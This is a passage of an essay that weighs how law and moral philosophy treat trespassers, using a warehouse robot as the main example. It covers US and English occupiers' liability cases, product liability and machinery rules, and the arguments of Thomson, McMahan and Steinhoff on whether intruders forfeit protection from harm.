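In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the Supreme Court of California replaced this arrangement with a single duty of reasonable care. James Rowland, a guest in Nancy Christian's flat, was badly injured when the cracked handle of a bathroom tap broke. Christian knew about the crack and had not told him. As Driscoll points out, Rowland was a licensee and would probably have won under the old rules. The court used his case to make a broader change, declaring that "a man's life or limb does not become less worthy of protection" because he enters land without permission. Courts would now weigh a person's status along with other factors, such as the foreseeability of the harm, the burden of preventing it and the availability of insurance.

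The court soon applied the new rule to a trespasser. According to *Breaking the Law and Getting Paid for It* (2009), a student had repeatedly asked a power company to move a street lamp that had tipped to within ten inches of the fire escape outside his bedroom. The company knew that he had twice unscrewed the bulb. When he tried again, the lamp electrocuted him. He was technically trespassing on the company's lamp, but the court held that a jury should decide whether the company had been negligent.

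Several states followed California, but some legislatures objected. Colorado's courts adopted a single duty, but its legislature restored the categories in 1990. California's own legislature feared that burglars would sue, so it barred claims against owners by anyone injured on the property while or after committing any of 25 listed felonies. Even that law leaves owners liable for their willful, wanton or criminal conduct.

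*The Status of Trespassers on Land* (Henderson, 2009) cites a 2008 count from the draft of the Third Restatement, in which eight states required the same reasonable care toward trespassers as toward everyone else: Alaska, California, Hawaii, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire and New York. Forty-two jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, kept some version of the older rules for trespassers, and New Jersey had a hybrid. Many of the forty-two had merged the categories of invitee and licensee, so they distinguished only between people with permission and people without it.

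The Third Restatement instead proposed a duty of reasonable care toward everyone who enters the property (section 51), except "flagrant" trespassers (section 52). According to *Intentional Trespass*, possessors must only avoid injuring flagrant trespassers intentionally, willfully or wantonly, and take reasonable care of any who appear to be in danger and helpless. The Restatement gives a burglar as a clear example of a flagrant trespasser and a child who strays next door while playing as a clear example of an ordinary one, but leaves each state to decide where the line falls between them.

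From 2011, several state legislatures, including those of Texas and Ohio, also reacted against this by writing the traditional rule into statute before their courts could adopt the new one. Nevada, one of the eight, enacted the traditional rule in 2015. The 2008 count therefore overstates how many states treat trespassers like everyone else, unless other states have since begun to do so.

### The owner's freedom and the trespasser's safety

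Defenders of the older rules start from the owner's right to use land freely. Driscoll argues that the categories protect this right, and that clear rules let owners know in advance what they have to do. Another argument is economic, and Henderson takes it from the judge Richard Posner. Owners find it hard to foresee where trespassers will go, while trespassers can easily avoid injury by staying out. Lord Reid accepted part of this in *Herrington*. He thought most occupiers would face an impossible expense if they had to keep out every child or make all their land safe for children.

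A judge in *Videan v British Transport Commission* (1963) made the same point about moving machinery. Railways may run trains through stations at speed, and landowners may fell trees, without stopping for the mere possibility that a trespasser is nearby. Railways could not run a practical service if trains slowed down whenever someone might be on the line.

Critics reply that the categories rank property above life. *Breaking the Law and Getting Paid for It* quotes the law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who mock the old rule as a belief that "my money is more important than your life". Lord Pearson, another judge in *Herrington*, added that conditions had changed since 1929. City children had less room to play and less supervision, and could wander into the path of faster vehicles, heavier machinery and live electricity.

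The two sides mostly disagree about precautions for trespassers who have not yet arrived. Posner's argument is much weaker once the owner knows someone is inside. The owner no longer has to guess where a trespasser might be, and often need only stop a machine. A person whose leg is stuck under a conveyor can no longer avoid the danger by staying out.

Henderson himself objects to the word "flagrant" in the Third Restatement. He argues that trespass does not come in degrees, because everyone who knowingly crosses a boundary without a right to do so disregards the owner's right equally. A hiker who enters to admire the view may have more contempt for private property than a thief does. He thinks the drafters really mean that some trespassers don't deserve protection, and he would have them say "undeserving" or "reprehensible" and then give courts rules for deciding who that is. Without such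 rules, judges and juries could favour the people they like. He also finds it odd that a person too wicked to deserve reasonable care becomes entitled to it after falling into a pit.

The reply to that last point is that the two rules concern different questions. Making an owner pay for lighting and railings to protect burglars may be unfair, but that does not make it fair to leave a burglar dying in the pit when a telephone call would bring help. Henderson's complaint about the word "flagrant" is harder to answer, because a court that applies it to someone has morally judged that person without admitting it.

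Christie (2011), in *A Comment on Restatement Third of Torts' Proposed Treatment of the Liability*, found a contradiction in the draft's treatment of repeated trespass. If a commuter runs across the same private yard every morning despite being told not to, each crossing makes the trespass look more flagrant, which reduces the care the owner owes, but also makes the next crossing easier to foresee. An owner who leaves a hidden danger in the path of someone certain to come may be acting recklessly. The commuter's protection would therefore fall with the first few trespasses and rise again after many more. The Second Restatement avoided this because it treated frequency only as evidence of where people would be.

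Supporters of the new rule say its vagueness is deliberate. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *FAQ*, the drafters left "flagrant" undefined so that a legislature could define it to suit its own values. Christie replies that a Restatement is meant to make the law more uniform, and a term that each state defines differently does not do that. *Breaking the Law and Getting Paid for It* defends the draft by arguing that courts reach much the same results whichever rule they apply. But that comparison rests on few decisions, because most of the states with a single duty had never applied it to a trespasser.

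Massachusetts kept its old rule for a more practical reason. In *Schofield v. Merrill* (1982), its highest court worried that jurors had no shared view of whether an ordinary careful landowner looks out for adult trespassers at all, so they would have to invent the duty before applying it. This is a fair objection to asking a jury how many fences a farmer should build, but it is less persuasive when a driver has seen someone in front of a tractor and can stop.

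### Moving machinery and people the owner has noticed

American law has long distinguished more sharply than English law between a condition of the land, such as a hole in the ground, and an activity, such as driving a forklift or swinging a robot arm. Section 336 of the Second Restatement requires a possessor of land to use reasonable care in any activity once the possessor has reason to know that a trespasser is there. For a dangerous condition, the possessor usually has only to give a warning, and only if the danger is serious and hard to see.

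The New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Duty to trespasser; activity of owner* (2025) requires an owner to use ordinary care in an activity that could kill or badly injure people. The duty applies if the owner should know that trespassers constantly enter the area or are dangerously close, and also has reason to believe that they will not realize the risk.

Lord Denning thought that occupiers should owe trespassers reasonable care in their activities, even where they owed little for the state of the land. In *Herrington*, Lord Pearson and Lord Diplock rejected this distinction. *Addie* shows why, since the haulage wheel was harmless until someone started it and the claim still failed. Lord Diplock also saw no difference between starting a machine when a child is known to be beside it and leaving it running after the child approaches. On that view, the fact that a robot's arm was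 already moving would not help its owner's defence.

The High Court revived the distinction between the state of premises and activities on them in *Ovu v London Underground Ltd* (2021). Master McCloud concluded that the 1984 Act covers dangers arising from the state of premises, including what people do to them, and leaves other careless activities to the ordinary law of negligence. The judge relied partly on *Revill v Newbery*, in which a man guarding his shed fired through the door and hit a would-be burglar. The shooting was an activity, and the burglar's claim against him succeeded.

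Of these cases, *Ovu* is also the closest to the situation of a machine that detects an intruder. On a freezing night in January 2017, Bernard Ovu, who was drunk, walked through the emergency gates at Canning Town station in London. A silent alarm went off in the control room, and a monitor automatically showed the camera pictures. The one employee on duty assumed that Ovu had gone back to the platform and closed a gate without first searching the area, although procedure required a search. Ovu tried to get back in, waited by the gate for 11 minutes, and later fell down a flight of stairs and died. The alarm had gone off 92 times in less than eight months, so the company knew that people went into that area.

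Ovu's family lost, even though the equipment had detected him. The stairs were ordinary and in good repair, and the court did not think London Underground had to protect anyone, trespasser or passenger, from the obvious risk of falling on them. Master McCloud added that staff might have owed him a duty if they had been using the stairs and had carelessly tripped or pushed him. The court expressed no view on a trespasser who was trapped, because Ovu could have left through a door to the street.

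Under the DC Courts' *Whiteru v. WMATA* (2025), a passenger who falls backwards into a closed part of the transport system generally becomes a trespasser, even by accident. If the operator knows or has reason to know that the person is there and is injured, trapped or otherwise in danger, it must take ordinary care not to cause harm and must also provide reasonable help, so merely stopping its trains would not be enough.

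These rules suggest how the law would treat a robot whose sensors register everyone who comes near it, but this is an inference, because none of the cases involved such a robot. Any trespasser the sensors detect is close to being a discovered trespasser. The law excused owners because they could not be expected to know who was on their land, and that reason does not apply to a company whose scanner has just detected something in front of the robot's arm. Moving the arm is an activity, so section 336 would then require the company to move it with reasonable care.

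Section 336 covers a possessor who has "reason to know" of a trespasser as well as one who actually knows, and the 1984 Act needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone is there. A scanner's signal could therefore matter even if it does not count as the company's knowledge. The company might argue that it does not, because Lord Diplock wrote that a corporation learns facts through the eyes and ears of its employees, "even the humblest", and a scanner is not an employee. If the robot stops at two in the morning and nobody reads the log, perhaps nobody knows that anyone was there. But suppose the warehouse's log shows forty stops in a month, all after closing time and all on the side where the fence is lowest. A company that kept such a log and ignored it would have trouble arguing that it had no grounds to expect climbers.

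Lord Diplock thought the law should condemn anyone who sees a danger signal and does not bother to think about it. The programmer who told the robot to treat after-hours objects as fallen crates would be in a worse position, because that programmer decided in advance to ignore the signal.

Some trespassers would still remain undiscovered. A scanner set to detect adult legs may miss a small child, and a person can lie behind a pallet where no sensor reaches. The rule could also discourage owners from installing sensors, because an owner without them knows less and may therefore owe less. Lord Diplock's view that occupiers need not look for trespassers gives them no reason to buy a scanner. American law on known trespassers is not uniform. Illinois's statute forbids only willful and wanton conduct toward adult trespassers, even when the owner knows they are there, though Illinois courts have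 listed discovered trespassers among the exceptions that require greater care.

### A donkey in the road

Occupiers' duties matter less on a public road, where everyone must take care for everyone else, but a person can still be in the wrong place there. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a donkey's owner tied its forefeet together and left it to graze on the highway. A wagon drawn by three horses came down a slope at a fair speed, with the driver some way behind, and ran over and killed the donkey, which could not get out of the way.

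At the time, people whose own carelessness had contributed to their loss normally recovered nothing, but the donkey's owner won. Lord Abinger held that the driver could have avoided the animal with proper care, so it did not matter that the donkey should not have been there. Baron Parke thought any other rule would excuse a driver who ran over goods left in the road, or even a man asleep in it.

American courts developed the case into a doctrine called last clear chance. If the injured person was careless but the defendant had the last opportunity to avoid the accident, the defendant had to pay. The doctrine suits a machine with working sensors fairly well. A burglar who breaks an ankle under the robot arm was careless to be there, but he can no longer leave and the robot can still stop. The same reasoning would apply to a pedestrian who crosses unlawfully and falls in front of a car.

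The last clear chance doctrine was a crude remedy, because one side still bore the whole loss. In 1945 Parliament let English courts reduce damages according to the claimant's share of responsibility, and most American states later adopted similar rules. Once judges could divide the loss, they had less need to ask who had the last chance. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally deny damages to people who were partly at fault, so the doctrine remains useful there.

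Dividing the loss also keeps a trespasser's misconduct separate from the duty of care. In *Revill*, the court cut the burglar's damages by two-thirds because he had come to steal, but the man who shot him still had a duty not to shoot him carelessly. According to Ott Law's *Eric Humphrey v. Charles Glenn and Dale Glenn*, the Missouri jury valued the trespasser's loss at $100,000 and assigned him half the fault, though the state's highest court overturned the verdict and sent the case back. In Tomlinson's case, the Court of Appeal would have given him a third of his damages, but the House of Lords held that the council owed him no duty, so he received nothing.

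### What the manufacturer owes to bystanders

The robot's manufacturer may be liable as well as the company that uses it. The categories of visitor do not protect a manufacturer, because they grew out of the rights of people who possess land. For a long time manufacturers could argue instead that they owed care only to those who bought from them directly. New York's highest court rejected that defence for dangerous products in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), which Open Casebook's *Duty* reprints. A wheel had collapsed on Donald MacPherson's car, and the court held Buick liable to him although he had bought the car from a dealer.

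California extended strict liability, which requires a defect but no proof of carelessness, to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). The court reasoned that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product or choose a reputable brand. A trespasser likewise has no say in which robot a warehouse buys. A court might still ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that anyone would be there, so a child in a home or a shop would have an easier case than a burglar behind a locked fence.

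The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product has a right to compensation, whether or not that person bought it, used it or had permission to be near it. Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can continue to learn after its sale. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

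If a manufacturer programmed a robot to keep moving whenever the badge list was empty, the robot would plausibly be defective, since the public can reasonably expect a machine that has detected a child to stop. The directive allows courts to reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability when the injured person was also at fault, but not because someone else, such as the employee who left the gate open, helped to cause the accident. If the robot did €100,000 of harm to the burglar and a court found the burglar 60 per cent responsible, the manufacturer would owe €40,000. It would owe the full amount for the same injury to the child, whom a court would be unlikely to blame.

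## The moral argument, premise by premise

The law on trespassers varies by state and changes with new statutes, so it cannot settle whether a machine ought to be as careful with a burglar as with a technician. The moral argument for keeping harm avoidance separate from permission has four premises.

1. A person's claim not to be injured does not come from having permission to be where they are.
2. Someone who enters without permission forfeits, at most, what is proportionate to that wrong.
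3. Lack of permission is weak evidence that a person threatens anyone.
4. A machine often cannot know whether someone had a good reason or an excuse for entering.

The weaker claims need fewer of these premises and less help from other assumptions.

| Claim | Premises it needs | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate injury | 1 and 2, plus 3 if the owner treats entry as a sign of danger | Serious injury is out of proportion to entering without permission |
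| Equal response | 1 and 2; people who reject 2 can rely on 1, 3 and 4 | Stopping costs little compared with an injury, and letting a machine run into someone counts as injuring them |
| Equal precaution | 1 and 2, though even all four are not enough | Everyone has an equal claim to protection in advance, whatever it costs and however unlikely they are to come |

### Permission to enter and the claim not to be hurt

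Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) sorts legal relations into matching pairs. When one person has a right, another has a duty, and when one person has a privilege, another has no right to object. Philosophers now usually call the right a claim and the privilege a liberty. Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977) explains that people are at liberty to do something when they have no duty to refrain from it. People with a claim have more than a liberty, because others owe them something.

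In these terms, the warehouse company has a claim that the burglar stay out of the robot cell, so the burglar has a duty to stay out and no liberty to enter. Whether the company may let the robot's arm hit the burglar depends on a separate question, which is whether the burglar has a claim against the company not to be hit. The burglar's duty to stay out does not answer that question. Anyone who thinks the burglar loses this claim by entering has to add a principle that connects breaching the duty to losing the claim.

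A liberty does not create a claim either. Feinberg points out that someone may be at liberty to do something while everyone else is at liberty to interfere. Two shoppers may both reach for the last loaf, and neither owes it to the other. So the technician's permission to enter the cell does not by itself explain why the robot must not hit the technician.

If permission explained the technician's claim, the company could remove it by cancelling the badge while the technician was still inside. Nobody thinks that cancelling the badge would make it acceptable for the arm to keep swinging. A better explanation is that the technician has the claim as a human being. Feinberg likewise understands the right not to be killed as one that people hold against everyone else "simply in virtue of their being human".

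A critic might answer that people have a right not to be injured unless they are trespassing. Thomson (1977), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, found a general problem with building such exceptions into rights. One has to work out when killing or injuring someone is permissible before one can write the exceptions, so the finished right cannot explain why it is permissible in those cases. The critic still needs an independent reason to think that trespassers lose their protection, and the usual candidate is that they forfeit it.

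### What a trespasser can forfeit

Forfeiting a right means losing it through one's own fault, while waiving it means giving it up voluntarily. Thomson tested the idea of forfeiture with a case in which Aggressor drives a tank at Victim, whose only way to survive is to fire an anti-tank gun. Most people think Victim may fire. In the next stage of the case, the tank stalls, and Aggressor gets out and breaks both ankles. Victim may no longer kill him, which is hard to explain if Aggressor simply forfeited his right to life. If Victim were a transplant surgeon, it would also be wrong to cut up Aggressor for his organs to save five patients.

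A defender of forfeiture can say that Aggressor regains the right once the danger is over. Thomson doubted this, because if Aggressor lost the right partly through his bad intentions, he should still lack it while he lies on the ground plotting his next attack. Whatever the explanation, he may not be killed at that point, even though he tried to kill someone a minute earlier. The same should hold even more clearly for a burglar who came only to steal some parcels and now lies under the robot arm with a broken ankle.

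Philosophers who write about self-defence say that people are "liable" to a harm when inflicting it would not wrong them. They disagree about what makes someone liable.

Thomson (1991) argued in *Self-Defense* that attackers lack the right not to be killed by you if they will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. On her view, they need not be at fault. You may blow up a truck that is chasing you around a meadow even if a villain has drugged the driver into temporary madness. But the right under attack must be very strong, so you may not kill a thief to keep your wallet or hat, even if the thief is a villain.

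McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, objected that Thomson's theory makes people liable for things they did not do, such as falling on someone after a villain pushes them off a cliff. He based liability on moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame but is still liable, because they chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" knowing this carried a small risk. On this view, liability comes in degrees. Unlike desert, it gives no reason to inflict harm when no one needs protecting.

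The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a third theory, by Jonathan Quong. He thinks people become liable by treating others as if those others lacked rights they in fact have. In his view, the amount of force a defender may use depends on the importance of the threatened right, regardless of how wicked the attacker is. He also thinks even guilty attackers keep a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could avoid inflicting with little sacrifice.

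These theories give different answers about the unlucky driver and the falling man, but similar ones about the burglar. A burglar violates a property right, is responsible for doing so and acts as if the owner had no right to keep people out. All three theories therefore let the owner use some force, such as pushing the burglar out of the door. Thomson excludes killing to protect a wallet. Quong makes the permitted force depend on the importance of the right, and McMahan requires it to be proportionate to the threat and to the burglar's responsibility for it. A crushed leg would be hard to justify under any of the three theories.

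Defensive force also has to be necessary, meaning the defender must use the least harmful effective means available, with some allowance for risk to the defender. *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* builds this limit into forfeiture itself, arguing that attackers lose their claims only against injuries that the defender knows will prevent the wrong. If a robot keeps stacking crates and hits a burglar, the blow is not a means of stopping the theft, and nobody knows that it will stop anything.

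A company might reply that its robot had no gentler option because it had no scanner and could not tell that anyone was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar excuse, in which a victim who owns a Taser and a gun destroys the Taser, then says that only the gun could have stopped the attacker. According to the entry, it is doubtful that this makes the shooting necessary, and the same doubt applies if a victim who expects an attack deliberately leaves the Taser at home. The doubt weakens as keeping the gentler option available becomes more expensive. A company that removes a working scanner so that its robot can run faster at night therefore has a weaker excuse than one that could never afford a scanner.

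### The case for letting thieves forfeit more

In *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, Steinhoff (2016) rejects the usual view of what is proportionate. He notes that courts in Weimar Germany allowed an owner to shoot at an apple thief if nothing else would stop the theft. He also complains that philosophers who find this obviously wrong rarely argue for that view.

One common argument is that life is worth more than property. Steinhoff replies that this is not enough, because attackers often forfeit things worth more than what they attack. In his example, Luisa swings a signed baseball bat worth €3,000 at Anna's €1,000 laptop, and Anna cuts the bat in half with a machete. Luisa can't reasonably complain that her bat was worth more. Steinhoff also imagines a kidnapper who imprisons thousands of people, one after another, for three years each. If only a threat to life could justify killing,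 nobody would ever be justified in killing him to stop him.

Steinhoff then argues that some thieves have no right not to be killed. A thief who would have shot someone for stealing from him has no standing to object to being shot for stealing. Steinhoff also thinks that a reasonably fair society may decide how much force owners can use, much as it decides its rate of sales tax. In his view, people who steal in a society that accepts lethal defence of property know the rule and accept the risk.

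This is a serious challenge to the second premise, and the baseball bat example shows that proportionality is not a simple comparison of prices. But Steinhoff is discussing only force that is necessary to stop a theft, so his argument does not cover a robot that injures a burglar because stopping would slow production. He accepts that killing a thief violates the thief's rights in a society that does not accept killing in defence of property, at least if the thief also rejects the practice. He also thinks a society needs a precautionary rule to protect innocent people, and that this rule can forbid force even against an aggressor who has no right to be spared. If a machine cannot tell a thief from a child, that is a good reason to have such a rule.

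### How much a missing badge shows

An owner may concede that intruders keep their rights and still argue the machine was defending someone. The owner would then be treating the intruder's lack of authorization as evidence of danger.

Suppose a warehouse records 200 entries in one year by people with no matching badge record. 150 are workers who followed a colleague through a gate, 30 are contractors with expired badges, 15 are lost visitors or children, and 5 are thieves. One of the thieves would attack anybody who got in the way. So the chance that a given person without a record will attack someone is 1 in 200. If the chance for a person with a valid badge is 1 in 100,000, the missing record makes an attack 500 times more likely. An attack is still very unlikely, and a machine that used force against everyone without a record would injure 199 people who would not have attacked anyone for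 each attacker.

These figures are invented, and the real ones will vary from site to site. A stranger in a bedroom at night is more likely to be dangerous than one in a warehouse aisle, so the premise is stronger in some places than in others. There is also no agreed threshold for how likely an attack must be before someone may use force to prevent it. Alexander points out in *Self-Defense* (2011) that all self-defence is preemptive, yet almost none of the large literature on it discusses what probability is enough. Thomson explicitly left the question open.

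McMahan's account suggests that someone who mistakes an innocent person for a threat should bear the harm of that mistake. He imagines a man whose car breaks down on a stormy night near the hiding place of his identical twin, an escaped murderer. The man knocks at a house to ask for a telephone, and the frightened resident lunges at him with a knife. The resident has much better evidence of a threat than a missing badge would provide, and may be acting reasonably. McMahan still thinks the resident becomes liable to defensive force, because the man at the door has done nothing to lose his rights. By the same reasoning, the cleaner who followed a technician into the cell would keep all their rights even though a computer had classed them as an intruder.

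### People with good reasons to be there

Some people who enter without permission do nothing wrong. Feinberg described a hiker caught in a sudden blizzard in the high mountains. The hiker finds a locked cabin, boarded up for the winter, and breaks a window to get in. For three days the hiker eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was plainly justified, but that the owner's right still existed, since the hiker ought to pay for the damage. He used Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means doing something that someone has a right to stop you from doing, and violating it, which means infringing it wrongly. Because the hiker was justified, the hiker infringed the owner's right but did not violate it.

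Suppose the owner had fitted the cabin with heavy steel shutters that close whenever a window opens and nobody has used a registered key. If the shutters have no sensor to detect obstructions, they may crush the hiker's arm. The system's record would correctly show that the hiker had no permission, but it would omit the blizzard.

The Supreme Court of Vermont decided a real case of this kind, *Ploof v. Putnam*, in 1908. Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm began, and he tied his boat to a private dock. The dock owner's employee untied it. The storm drove the boat ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The court held that necessity could justify mooring there without permission, and let Ploof's claim against the owner proceed.

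In Hohfeld's terms, the family had a liberty to use the dock during the storm and also a claim that the owner not cast them off. Untying a stranger's boat or locking a stranger out of a building is harmless in good weather, but either can injure someone in an emergency. The case therefore matters even for automatic systems that only remove people or keep them out.

The robot cell would have difficulty recognizing a child, a rescuer or an evacuee. A child who crawls through the conveyor gap has no good reason to be there but is too young to blame, and so has an excuse but not a justification. A packer who climbs in to free a trapped technician is justified, and so is a visitor who runs through the cell because a fire has blocked the corridor. To classify them correctly, the machine would need information about the child's age, the packer's intentions and which exits are on fire.

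Better equipment could supply some of this information. A designer could, for example, connect the cell to the fire alarm so that the robots stop and the gates unlock during an evacuation. The premise is only that a machine *often* cannot know, and it may become less true as sensors improve. Meanwhile, if the robot stops for a burglar who had no excuse, the company loses a little production, whereas if it fails to stop for the evacuee, it may kill someone who did nothing wrong. Even a reader who agrees with Steinhoff about thieves therefore has a reason to accept equal response.

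### The intruder chose the risk

The burglar is an adult who climbed a fence, probably passed a warning sign, and knew that warehouses contain dangerous machinery. He accepted that danger to get the parcels. It seems odd for him to demand that the company protect him from a risk he could have avoided by staying at home. Steinhoff argues more sharply that if thieves value their lives so little that they will risk them for some item, they can hardly complain when society values them just as little.

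The objection treats knowing about a risk as giving up a claim. Someone who walks home through a rough neighbourhood knows that a mugger may attack, but does not thereby permit the mugging. McMahan makes a related point about the pedestrian in the path of the unlucky driver. The pedestrian could have avoided the danger by staying home, but the driver is liable because the driver set a dangerous object moving. Likewise, the company set the arm moving in the warehouse. The comparison is imperfect, since McMahan's pedestrian is innocent and the burglar is not, but the burglar's theft does not make the company any less responsible for the arm.

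The company also decides how large the risk is. Once the scanner detects the burglar, the robot can stop, so the danger is no longer a fixed feature of the place, like a cliff. A company that tells the robot to continue cannot justify that decision by saying that the burglar expected it. In a Connecticut case on poisoned chickens, the court made much the same point about owners who posted warnings about spring guns.

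A person's choice to take a risk affects what the company should do beforehand, and is a further reason not to light the top of the fence for adults who have decided to climb it. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the company owes everyone equal precaution, but only for adults who knew what they were doing, because the child and the evacuee did not choose the risk in the relevant sense.

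### Honest users should not pay for rule-breakers

The burden of safeguards falls mostly on people who follow the rules. Workers may receive lower wages, customers may pay higher prices, and passengers may wait while a train stops for somebody on the line. McMahan and other philosophers argue that fairness requires people to bear the burdens of the risks they create. Many people seem to agree, since respondents to surveys about driverless cars tend to prefer sparing pedestrians who obey the law.

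Responding equally to authorized and unauthorized people usually requires only a small sacrifice. If stopping and restarting the robot takes 40 seconds, and ten people a year enter the cell without permission, the company loses less than seven minutes of production a year. Equal response also benefits honest users, since their badge records can be wrong.

The objection is much stronger when the machine has to choose between two people. Suppose the arm is moving too fast to stop and can swerve only towards the technician or towards the burglar. On McMahan's view, when a harm cannot be divided, even a slight difference in responsibility for the situation can decide who should suffer it. This could justify sparing the technician, but the reason would be the burglar's responsibility for the danger, which the badge record does not measure. A child without a badge bears no responsibility, while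 a technician who has just disabled the brake bears a great deal. In any case, the machine ordinarily has to choose between injuring an intruder and losing some production.

Equal precaution can cost much more. If a company had to make every roof, fence and locked shaft as safe for intruders as its corridors are for workers, honest users could fairly ask why they should pay. This objection applies mainly to equal precaution.

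### Protection encourages intrusion

If everyone knows a robot will stop for anybody, teenagers may jump in front of it for fun, and a thief can halt a whole warehouse by standing in the right place. Making intrusion safer may also attract people who would otherwise be afraid to try, and the extra intrusions could cause more injuries than the safeguards prevent. Steinhoff similarly argues that if people may shoot kidnappers, fewer people will attempt kidnapping, so the permission could save many victims and even some kidnappers.

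Whether this happens is an empirical question, but an example shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose ten intruders a year enter the danger zone. If the robot ignores them, each has a 1 in 5 chance of serious injury, so the expected number of serious injuries is two a year. If it stops for them, the chance falls to 1 in 100 and the expected number to 0.1. The number of intruders would have to rise from ten to 200 a year before the robot that stops injured as many people as the one that doesn't.

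A hidden danger, like the Brineys' gun, also deters nobody. A burglar cannot see the code that keeps the robot moving after hours, and a small child could not understand a warning about it. Alarms and cameras can deter thieves and pranksters without injuring them.

The worry is better founded for some precautions. A padded landing inside the fence would protect people who climb it, but it would also make climbing more attractive. This is a reason to build a higher fence instead, and so a reason against equal precaution if that means giving intruders the same facilities as workers.

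### Refraining from harm and taking precautions

Most people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to protect them. *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) describes a strong presumption against causing harm, which applies even when someone is bound to suffer and the harm would be smaller if it were shifted to another person. If this is right, the duty not to hit the burglar may be very strict while the duty to buy extra lamps for the burglar's benefit is weak. Defenders of equal precaution therefore cannot support it just by pointing out how wrong it is to injure people.

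The objection is sound, and it is the clearest reason for accepting equal response without equal precaution. However, a company could misuse it by describing the robot's failure to stop as a mere failure to help. Thomson's version of the trolley case shows why that description is wrong. A trolley's brakes have failed, and its driver can either continue towards five workmen or turn onto a side track where there is one. Thomson says that a driver who does nothing kills the five. The driver is in charge of the vehicle that hits them, so doing nothing is different from standing beside the track and failing to rescue them.

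A company that starts a robot and lets it run into someone is in a similar position. The decision not to stop is part of how the company operates the machine, so the strict duty covers it. By the same reasoning, the company has some duty to take precautions, because it is about to run a dangerous machine where it may have reason to expect people. A fence and a working scanner are part of running the machine carefully. But the duty to take precautions can be weaker toward people who rarely come there.

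### A budget that covers one project

Suppose the warehouse robots already stop for everyone they detect, and the company has €100,000 left for safety work. It can pay for better guards on the packing line or for extra scanners along the low part of the fence, where people sometimes climb in and land close to a machine. Neither project works if the company pays for only half of it. The figures are invented.

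| Project | People at risk each year | Risk of serious injury per person now | Risk after the project | Injuries prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on the packing line | 200 workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.10 |
| Scanners along the fence | 4 intruders | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 |

Someone who wants to minimise injuries would buy the scanners, because they would prevent 1.6 serious injuries over ten years and the guards would prevent one. This calculation ignores whether people have permission to be there, but it depends on how many intruders there are. The scanners prevent 0.04 injuries a year for each intruder, so the two projects would prevent the same number of injuries at 2.5 intruders a year. With only two intruders a year, the same person would buy the guards.

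Someone who cares most about fairness might give less weight to injuries that people could have avoided by obeying the rules. If an intruder's injury counts for half as much as a worker's, the scanners score 0.08 and the guards 0.10, so the company should protect the workers. But the reason for the discount does not apply to children. If two of the four intruders are children whose injuries count in full, the scanners score 0.12 and are again the better choice. To apply this idea of fairness, the company has to know who climbs the fence and why, and it cannot learn that from a count of people without permission.

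Another idea of fairness gives priority to whoever faces the greatest risk. An intruder faces a 5 per cent risk in a single visit, 50 times a worker's annual risk, which seems to favour the scanners. But over a 40-year career, a worker's total risk is about 4 per cent, close to the intruder's. The answer therefore depends on whether the company should compare people's risks over a year or over a lifetime.

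A person who starts from rights would first ask whether either choice violates anyone's claim. The robots already stop for everyone they detect, so both groups have that protection. The workers have an additional claim because the company sends them to the packing line for its own profit and has agreed to look after them there. If the line is less safe than it reasonably should be, the company should buy the guards first, even though the scanners would prevent more injuries. The workers come first because the company owes them more, but this does not weaken the intruders' claim not to be injured. If the company has already met its duties to both groups, a rights-based view may leave it free to choose either option.

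If equal precaution means leaving workers and intruders with the same risk, neither project achieves it. Even after the company installs the scanners, an intruder's risk on one visit is ten times a worker's risk in a year. To make the two equal, the company would have to keep spending on the fence long after the same money could do more good elsewhere.

The three views also differ over equal response. Suppose the company could earn more by letting the robots keep working after hours when the scanners detect someone but no badge has opened the gate. The extra money would pay for changes that prevent 0.3 worker injuries a year, but the robots would injure 0.2 more intruders a year. Someone who only counts injuries should accept this, because the total falls by 0.1. Someone who discounts the injuries of rule-breakers would accept it even more readily, unless many of the intruders were children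 or had good reasons to be there. Someone who starts from rights would refuse, because the company would be injuring some people to fund the safety of others, much as Thomson's surgeon would if he cut up Aggressor for his organs.

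## Whom machine safety standards protect

Manufacturers design guards, scanners and brakes to meet laws and technical standards that define whom a machine must not hurt. Those definitions mostly don't depend on whether a person has permission to be there. Permission matters in a few cases, mainly where trained people have to work close to moving machinery, and it also affects which workplaces the standards cover.

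### Anyone in the danger zone

European Union machinery law protects every exposed person, so it covers all four people in the robot cell once they come within reach of the arm. The definition of an exposed person comes from Directive 2006/42/EC, which still applies in December 2026. Regulation 2023/1230 keeps the definition and replaces the directive on January 20, 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not change that date, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation.

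Some rules for employers are narrower. One set of work-equipment rules on the legal website Better Regulation defines an "exposed employee" as any employee in the danger zone. This would include the technician in the robot cell but not the child or the burglar. An employer knows who its staff are, but a manufacturer cannot know who will walk past the machine.

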